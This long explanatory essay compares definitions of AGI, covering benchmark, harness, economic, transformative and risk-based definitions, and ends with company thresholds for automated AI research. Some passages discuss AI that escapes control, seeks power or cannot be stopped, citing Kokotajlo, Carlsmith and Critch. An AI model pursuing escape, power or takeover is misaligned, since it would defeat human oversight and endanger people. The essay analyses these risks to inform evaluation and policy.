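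GPT-5 scores zero on memory, so the geometric mean of its published scores is zero. GPT-4's is also zero, so this measure shows no progress between the two models, which is absurd for most purposes. The average has the opposite fault, since a model can reach 90% while completely lacking one of the ten abilities.

Which profile is more worrying depends on the risk. Suppose a criminal project has ten steps, each drawing on one domain, and treat each score as the percentage chance of completing that step. Working alone, the even system would finish the project about 3% of the time (0.7 multiplied by itself ten times), and the uneven system would never finish it, because it can't do three of the steps. If a human accomplice can reliably do any three steps, the even system's chance rises only to 8%, but the uneven system succeeds every time, because the accomplice does the three it can't.

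A security agency should look at a system's strongest domains, since accomplices can supply the abilities it lacks. If the worry is that a system might carry out a long plan without help, a complete lack of one necessary ability is some protection, at least until somebody attaches a tool that supplies it. Real projects don't need all ten abilities equally, so a system that can't hear may be no worse at writing malicious software.

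### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September 2026, referring to Astra, a model trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already called the model's release the beginning of "the AGI era". He said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and thought people might look back on the period as the time when AGI was created.

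Neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out. The society, which is linked to a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's known results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. Some of the proposed tests had never been tried on Astra, and the only evidence for Turing's imitation game came from earlier GPT models.

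The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but a stronger internal model had found it and Astra had only formalized and checked it. The AGI Society warned against crediting one system with the work of several.

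The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied to Huang by citing ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had agreed with him that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and accuses independent critics of changing their criteria. The complaint has some force, because Marcus had signed a definition that requires only what a well-educated adult can do, although Huang and Brockman had not set any criteria themselves.

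### 62.7% or 99.9%

Astra's most famous result was on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both that score and a second one, 62.7%. The same model produced both scores, but with a different *harness*, which is the software around a model that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

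ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. It keeps the notes a model chooses to write but discards the rest of the model's reasoning between moves. The adapted harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations to fit its context window.

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but that explains little of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapted one. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapted harness, a result that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* singled out as the most telling. The adapted harness also cost less to run, with the 99.9% run costing about $19,000 and the 62.7% run on the standard harness costing $26,000.

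OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in July. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the model scored higher when it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that it used a common setup to keep comparisons fair.

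In September, many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, implying that the new model accounted for the whole difference. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement in two months.

Later models show the same gap.

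| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Most of the newer figures are from Faisal. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model, is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. A score so far above 81.2% almost certainly involved an adapted one. If so, which model leads depends on the harness, with GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on the adapted harness and Fable 5.2 ahead on the standard one.

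A benchmark score measures a whole system, made up of a model, its harness, its tools and its effort setting. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed an open model to run on a single graphics card and had it keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The resulting system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. The games there are not the ones in Astra's test, so the score doesn't prove that Frieder's system is better than Astra with the standard harness. It does show that a smaller model can score well with careful engineering, which Frieder attributes to many design choices together rather than any single one.

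Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. The standard harness is fairer for comparing developers' underlying models. The adapted score is more useful to a company that wants to know what it will get when it buys Astra, because customers can use those features too. The adapted harness is also fairer in one respect for comparing Astra with people, since the human players kept their memories from one move to the next. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which in effect makes good note-taking part of the test.

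### What the definitions imply about Astra

Legg and Hutter's formula gives no answer about Astra, because it has no threshold and nobody can calculate it.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was more efficient than people in its use of actions. With the adapted harness at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But it was much less cost-efficient. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the cost of Astra's best run would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

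The larger obstacle is the word "any", because the games are short and each has fixed rules and a definite goal. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained this position after Astra's result. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers adaptability and fluid intelligence, a very specific part of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

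ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Its designers look for tasks that people can do and AI still can't, so low AI scores on a new version are partly a result of how the tasks are chosen. This is a sensible way to find the remaining gaps, but it makes the series poorly suited to measuring progress over many years, because a score of 30% on one version doesn't mean the same thing as 30% on the next.

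Astra's place on the grid of levels is uncertain for a more basic reason. The levels are percentiles of skilled adults, while most benchmark scores are percentages of tasks completed. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench could be far above or far below the median professional's. Astra is surely past Emerging in mathematics and programming, but calling it a Competent AGI would require testing skilled adults on the same broad set of tasks.

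Astra would need full marks in all ten domains to meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, including memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. Their published scores stop at GPT-5. A new assessment would also have to decide whether to count the harness, the software around the model. If that software saves a model's notes to a file and brings them back next month, the system retains the information even though the model has learned nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues might not count this, because they want to test the underlying abilities and are wary of what they call "compensatory strategies", but an employer probably would.

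### One claim, five families of definition

In June 2026, a few months before Astra's release, J. E. Aguilera Briones made this kind of comparison more formally in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. He examined the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025.

| Family of definitions | What it counts | Does the claim pass? |
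|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, given a favourable choice of tasks |
| Economic | Work that AI could take over | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
| Levels | Position on a grid | No, the systems are "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | The full profile of human abilities | No |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning new tasks | No |

The claim holds under only one family of definitions, in which the person making the claim chooses the tasks. Aguilera Briones traces much of the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but require the adult's whole range of abilities. The claim sounds as demanding as their definition, but it requires only superiority on "many" tasks.

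He also rated how well each family would serve as a public standard, using five criteria, including whether it leads to a clear test and specifies which humans to compare against. The performance family did worst, with four low ratings out of five. The psychometric and skill-acquisition families did best, each with three high ratings and two middling ones.

Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, sorted them into families, wrote the criteria and gave the scores, and no one has checked whether a second rater would agree. He also composed the claim from arguments in circulation, so no particular person is on record as having made it. Because the claim is about "many" tasks, it was always likely to fail under any definition that requires all of them. He rated the definitions on how well they settle public disputes, so someone who wanted a forecast or an early warning might rate them differently.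 He admits most of this, and calls the work a plausibility argument that still needs independent testing.

Some of the evidence is also out of date. The verdict under the skill-acquisition definition relied on the best competition entry's 2025 score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The winning score is now 91.25%, so a supporter of the claim could reasonably ask to have that row of the table reassessed.

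## What do definitions by economic and social impact measure?

Definitions of general intelligence disagree about GPT-6 Astra partly because each one tests different things. An impact-based definition seems to avoid this problem because it measures changes in the economy, so nobody has to decide how much memory or mathematics should count. But many so-called economic definitions measure the work AI *could* do, not its actual effects, so they are capability-based definitions that take their tasks from the labour market.

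### From Simon's organisations to Nilsson's job list

In a 1960 essay, Herbert Simon predicted that machines able to fill any role in an organisation would be possible in much less than 25 years, but added that this "says nothing of how we shall use them". In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) considers this distinction between what machines can do and how people use them central to the essay.

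Simon relied on the principle of comparative advantage, by which work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. If computers do arithmetic 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only 100 times faster than stenographers, an hour of computer time replaces 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation. Companies would therefore use their computers for bookkeeping. Simon expected them to employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers were faster at both jobs.

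This depends on computer time being scarce, since a company with plenty of cheap computers would use them for dictation too. People would still be relatively better at some work, but that work might pay very little. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote that technologists agree machines could eventually do almost all jobs for less than a human needs to live on.

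In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, Simon argued that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He pointed out that US unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technological change. If he was right, the unemployment rate is a poor measure of progress in AI.

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an *employment test* to replace the Turing test. A program passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample list included dishwashers, roofers' helpers, geographers and marriage counsellors. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these, and replied that human-level AI means being able to do so.

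Nilsson's test measures capability, because the score would be the same whether or not any employer had bought a machine. The score also depends on how testers count jobs. Geographers and retail salespeople each have one entry on the list, although there are far more retail salespeople. The list also goes out of date. Most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, so a machine could do every job on a 1940 list and still be unable to do most people's work today.

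### Transformative AI

Defining transformative AI by a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution leaves a great deal to judgment, so Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition in 2016. An AI system meets it if it fits any one of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a transition.
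- It could do, unaided and at about the same cost as people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Fixing the year avoids the problem of an ageing list, but the choice between counting jobs and counting wages still matters. Suppose an economy has six workers who earn $20,000 each and four who earn $80,000 each. A system that can do only the four better-paid jobs covers 40% of jobs but 73% of wages, so it qualifies by wages but not by jobs.

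Testers could check the description about jobs and wages before the world had changed much, but the other two require somebody to look back and decide what caused a transition. Forecasters have therefore looked for abilities that would probably lead to one. AISafety.info describes two: Ajeya Cotra's "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs, and Karnofsky's later idea of a process that automates scientific and technological research. Both are easier to recognize in advance than a new industrial revolution, but forecasters who use them have to assume that the ability would have the expected effect.

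People now also use the word "transformative" for much smaller changes. By 2018, consultants were already using it to describe AI's effects on banks. Open Philanthropy, the funder Karnofsky wrote for, published a note stressing that it meant something far larger than most people do when they talk about a "4th industrial revolution".

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* addresses this confusion by dividing the term into three levels. All three require *practically irreversible* change, meaning change that even a motivated group could not undo with the knowledge and resources available. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

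| Level | What changes | Historical comparison | Possible route through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance or swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity | Controlling computers through ordinary language |
| Radically transformative | Most aspects of life, and the long-run trend in wealth or well-being | The industrial revolution | Systems that together do most paid work |

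Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use these levels to argue against requiring AI to be humanlike. A government could use face recognition and automated analysis of messages to make organised dissent nearly impossible, and no part of that system would need common sense or the ability to hold a conversation. Terms like "human-level AI" obscure this risk because they suggest that people need worry only about systems with a broad, human range of abilities. Even the radical level doesn't require one humanlike machine, because many separate services could together do most jobs. This is a strong argument against using resemblance to people as a warning sign, but not against comparing a system's results with people's.

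Irreversibility is harder to defend as a requirement for every level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in software because they think people can largely reverse it. By that standard, a serious harm that lasts twenty years might not count at any level. They also define each level by a technology's *potential* to cause change. This lets them classify a system early, but they admit that nobody can be certain of its effects in advance.

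### OpenAI's charter, growth and profit

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". This is a test of capability, so a system that had never left the laboratory could qualify. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or kinds of task. It also doesn't mention cost, so a very cheap system that did mediocre work could take over half of all paid work without meeting the definition.

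A definition based on growth measures impact. METR lists a standard of 10% annual growth, which comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. At that rate the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at a more usual 3%. Some economists have discussed growth of around 30%, which would double it in less than three. Statisticians already publish growth figures, and AI developers can't raise them by training a model on the test, as they can with a benchmark score. But growth can have other causes, such as recovery from a recession, and GDP mostly counts what people pay for. If a free AI tutor replaced a paid one, the pupil might learn just as much while measured output fell.

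Other definitions measure profit. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, suggested judging an AI by its ability to earn money, and the reported clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft set a much higher threshold of $100 billion in profits. Competition heavily affects whether a system could reach such a figure. If five companies sold equally capable systems, a price war could keep each company's profits below $100 billion, while a monopolist with a weaker system might exceed that amount.

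The clause mattered because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to iClarified (2026), an independent panel would have decided this under earlier terms. On 27 February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed, but on 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Simon Willison, who also traces the AGI clause's earlier wording, took that phrase to mean that the clause had ended (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone.

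The companies replaced a disputed milestone with dates and a cap on payments, which are much easier to verify. By the time OpenAI's president said that September that he thought AGI had arrived, the payments no longer depended on whether he was right.

### Capability times adoption

AI's impact is roughly what it can do multiplied by how much people use it. Suppose one system could do 60% of the tasks in an economy, but employers use it for only a twentieth of those, so it does 3% of all tasks. A weaker system that could do 10% of the tasks, but that employers use for half of them, does 5%. Judged by impact alone, the weaker system ranks higher. A sudden rise in impact is also ambiguous, because it could come from a better model, a lower price or a change in the law.

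Even when a change is visible, it is hard to show that AI caused it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was not strongly connected to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. Something other than AI may have reduced hiring in those occupations.

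Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate capability from its economic effects. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, and 38 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. They described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, it can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers stressed to participants that the scenarios described capability and that adoption might lag behind. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the US economy both without assuming any scenario and assuming a particular one had happened.

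| Economists' median forecast | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10.1% | 24.2% |
| Share of work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 40.0% | 62.0% |

An economy growing 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, as Simon had expected average incomes to do. Even if machines could outdo people at most kinds of work by 2030, the typical economist in the survey would expect AI to assist with less than a quarter of working hours that year, and growth to stay far below 10%. Such machines would plausibly be AGI under OpenAI's charter, but they might have little visible effect on economic statistics for decades. The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal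 computers did.

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about economics. Karger and colleagues used the survey to test this by dividing up the variation in economists' forecasts of growth for 2030. About 84% came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

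A rough calculation shows why the last figure is so small. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only about 0.13 percentage points. Disagreement about capability matters little among people who expect even enormous capability to have a modest effect, but it would matter a great deal among people who expect growth of 30% to follow.

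The economists may also have underestimated the effects. The survey website prominently displayed historical figures, which could have pulled their forecasts towards past values, and the rapid scenario may have been less extreme than what some people in the industry expect. Only a small fraction of the 4,866 experts the team contacted took part. AI experts expected larger effects than the economists did, but their median growth forecast in the rapid scenario was still only 5.3% by the late 2040s.

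### The point of no return

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that visible growth may come too late to act on. He thought people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should care most about the *point of no return*, after which they can no longer do much to reduce the risk. Growth statistics are useful for that purpose only if they change before then.

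Economic measures might not rise before AI brings about a point of no return. A company could use a very capable system internally, perhaps to speed up its own AI research, before selling it to anyone. That system could escape control or give a small group decisive power without first raising the output of factories and hospitals. Kokotajlo has written about conquerors such as Cortés and Pizarro, who took over empires with small forces and no prior boom in the world economy. A point of no return could also come without a takeover, for instance if most of the industry came to depend on an unsafe design that was too expensive to replace.

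Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone raise the related possibility that radical change will arrive without narrower changes to serve as a warning, in which case governments would have to prepare very differently. Both arguments are reasons not to wait for impact, but neither provides another measure. Nobody can observe a point of no return directly, and people might disagree for years about whether they had passed it. Anyone who takes the idea seriously has to watch what comes earlier, such as what a system can do and who has access to it.

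### The case for watching impact

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. For example, a hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to connect it to patient records, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and a better model does little to speed up that work.

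They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Most benchmarks need checkable answers, so their scores may rise much faster than AI's usefulness in ordinary jobs. If this is right, governments that want to manage AI's effects on work should closely track how organisations use it. Karger and colleagues' economists mostly agree about the delays, but their agreement is a forecast, not independent evidence that the delays will last.

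Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. Kokotajlo's argument therefore conflicts with theirs less than it first appears to. Their argument is strongest for effects that depend on millions of employers and customers changing what they do, while his concerns an actor who doesn't need those people's cooperation. For example, criminals who steal a hacking agent can use it without procurement approval, and a laboratory can adopt its own model as soon as training ends.

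Organisations still influence how much damage such an actor can do, because a company that repairs its software promptly is harder to attack. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call this kind of societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. But to judge how much resilience it needs, a government has to measure capability as well as past losses, because it needs to know what attackers will soon be able to do.

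### Tests of paid work

Some tests now give AI the kind of work people get paid for, which puts them between exam-style benchmarks and national statistics. They revive Nilsson's idea, but use specific tasks instead of whole jobs.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

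The *Remote Labor Index*, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had been paid to do, including architectural designs, animations and video games. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. When the index was published in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects.

These early scores are well out of date for current models, but the contrast between them is still useful because they came from the same autumn. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The freelance projects are often longer and involve many kinds of file, and one broken file can make the whole project worthless to a client. Depending on which test someone had read about, it could seem fair to say that AI can do half of professional work or that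 it can do almost no freelance projects.

Results from November 2026 show a similar problem with newer models. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI gave six of these models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

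Epoch mostly does research and data analysis, so the gap might be smaller or even reversed at a law firm. Its graders also judged their own kind of work by their own standards, which makes the result more useful to Epoch than to anyone else. But the faults they found would matter in many offices. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

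The models also ranked their own output above better human work. A company that uses one therefore can't safely rely on it to check its own work. Someone has to do the checking, and a score for the finished work doesn't include the time this takes.

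## Which capabilities matter for risk, and how are they measured?

People who study AI's risks try to measure dangerous capabilities in advance, because a hacking agent that a laboratory underrates could do damage long before it affects any economic statistic.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out much of the current framework for this work. It separates *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model could do serious harm, from *alignment evaluations*, which test whether it is inclined to. It recommends that developers use both when deciding how to train, release and secure a model. As a rule of thumb, it suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it pursues harmful goals itself.

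A model can meet that description without being general or humanlike. METR lists biological weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control as possible dangers of AGI, but adds that weaker systems could also pose these dangers to a lesser degree.

### From a harm to a test

A risk-based definition starts with a harm and works back to the ability needed to cause it. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a novice wants to attack a hospital's computers.

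Evaluators need to name a specific harm, such as an untrained person disabling a hospital's computers for several days. "Misuse of AI" would be too vague to test, and "any cyberattack" would be too broad, since it includes defacing a website.

A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a particular harm. It specifies who acts, what resources they have and what has to go right. The attacker in this example has a few thousand dollars, a search engine and no AI. Each percentage is the chance that the attacker completes a stage, given that they completed the earlier ones.

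| Stage | Chance without AI |
|---|---|
| Prepare: choose a hospital and gather tools | 80% |
| Enter: get into its network | 10% |
| Spread: reach the systems that the wards depend on | 2% |
| Disrupt: keep those systems down for days | 50% |

Multiplying the four gives 0.08%, or one success in 1,250 attempts.

A model that made preparation certain to succeed would raise the attacker's overall chance of success only slightly, to one in 1,000. A model that raised the chance of spreading through a network from 2% to 40% would make overall success 20 times as likely. Testers should therefore concentrate on this bottleneck, even if a model's help with preparation is easier to demonstrate.

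The laboratory recruits 200 novices and gives them all a search engine and a practice network. Half also get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. Two of the 100 people without the model complete the spread stage, compared with 25 of the 100 who have it. The difference between the groups is the model's *uplift*.

A risk threshold can be based on how many successful attacks society will tolerate. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt such an attack each year, and about 0.8 would succeed without AI. If society will tolerate at most two successes a year, the success rate at the spread stage must not exceed 5%. The rate in the test was 25%, which implies ten successes a year, so the model is well over the threshold.

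All of these estimates could be wrong. More people might try once success became more likely, and hospitals might improve their defences. But people can dispute each figure separately. For example, a hospital's security manager can challenge the 50%, and a statistician can challenge the test. The threshold is also unrelated to human-level skill, because professionals would do far better than 5%.

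Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, shows why it matters which attacker a threshold assumes. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns AI that could help well-funded teams develop new weapons. Such teams already have trained staff, so they are limited by access to the expertise of a few world-leading specialists. A model could pass the first threshold by explaining established methods clearly and still be far from the second.

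### Definitions by what an ability would make possible

Some writers have tried to define dangerous AI more broadly, without going through harms one at a time. In a 2021 report on AI that seeks power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith singled out what he called APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware:

- *Advanced* means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, political strategy or persuasion.
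- *Planning* means that it makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategically aware* means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system would gain by having power over people and its surroundings.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines *prepotent* AI by its effects. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's environment at least as much as humanity does, and people could not stop it. Karnofsky (2021) used the term PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

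A system that plans very well and outperforms every engineer could qualify as an APS system even if it couldn't recognize a face or hold a pleasant conversation. It couldn't be as narrow as a chess program, though, because strategic awareness requires some knowledge of people and institutions.

Prepotent AI could be much simpler. It could consist of automated factories that build more factories faster than anyone can shut them down. Their software might be no more sophisticated than a modern warehouse's, because the danger comes from their growth and the lack of a way to stop them.

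Karnofsky's process could consist of hundreds of separate programs, with one reading papers, another designing experiments and others running laboratory robots. No single program could do the whole job, and even together they might be useless for legal work or friendship.

Prepotence is the hardest of these to test, because the only way to find out whether people could stop a technology is to release it. The term is more useful for describing what developers must avoid than for deciding whether a particular model is acceptable. Testers can examine an APS system's planning and its skill at particular tasks, but they have to judge which tasks bring "real power". The system's awareness of power is harder to observe. Karnofsky's process is the easiest to measure, since research produces results that people can count and compare. The leading companies have adopted a narrower version of it, limited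 to research on AI.

### Company thresholds for automated AI research

AI that automates AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic gives this as a reason for testing how well AI can do AI research before testing it on research in other fields, such as energy or robotics. Anthropic also expects AI research to suit the current strengths of AI systems and to be easier to assess.

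Companies often revise their thresholds, so any quotation needs a date. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. The table uses the wording of Anthropic's July 2026 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| Company | Threshold for automated AI research | Other areas with thresholds |
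|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost, *or* AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI in high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI | *High:* as useful as giving each researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". *Critical:* "capable of recursively self improving", as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack |
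| Google DeepMind | *Acceleration:* "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". *Automation:* able to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation |

All three companies look for both an ability, such as replacing researchers, and an effect, faster progress. The effect is a kind of impact, but people inside the companies can observe it years before it could show up in national statistics.

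The required speed-ups differ a great deal. A laboratory whose progress tripled because of automation would be well past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speed-up. Under Google DeepMind's wording, whether tripling is "substantial" would be a matter of judgement, though it surely is.

Anthropic gives the most careful definition of doubling the rate of AI progress. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years' gains in one year, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it did not mean doubling researchers' productivity. Twice as much research effort may produce much less than twice the progress, for example if everyone is waiting for the same computers.

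### A threshold close to its limit

Anthropic's threshold soon proved difficult to apply. In a public document in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

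METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

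METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

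In the same week, Ajeya Cotra quoted Anthropic's filing for its public share offering, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

The policy's wording partly supports Cotra. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. That is less than double, but Anthropic requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling. It is less clear whether progress has doubled at all. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, while METR's baseline runs until October 2025, when AI may already have been helping. If it was, the true acceleration is larger than METR's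 figure.

An estimate of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether a company is above or below 2. Anthropic could have avoided some of the argument by stating in advance whether the bottom, middle or top of the range would count. Using the top would trigger safeguards sooner, but might impose them unnecessarily. Anthropic currently decides for itself whether the threshold has been reached.

### Code written by AI and faster research

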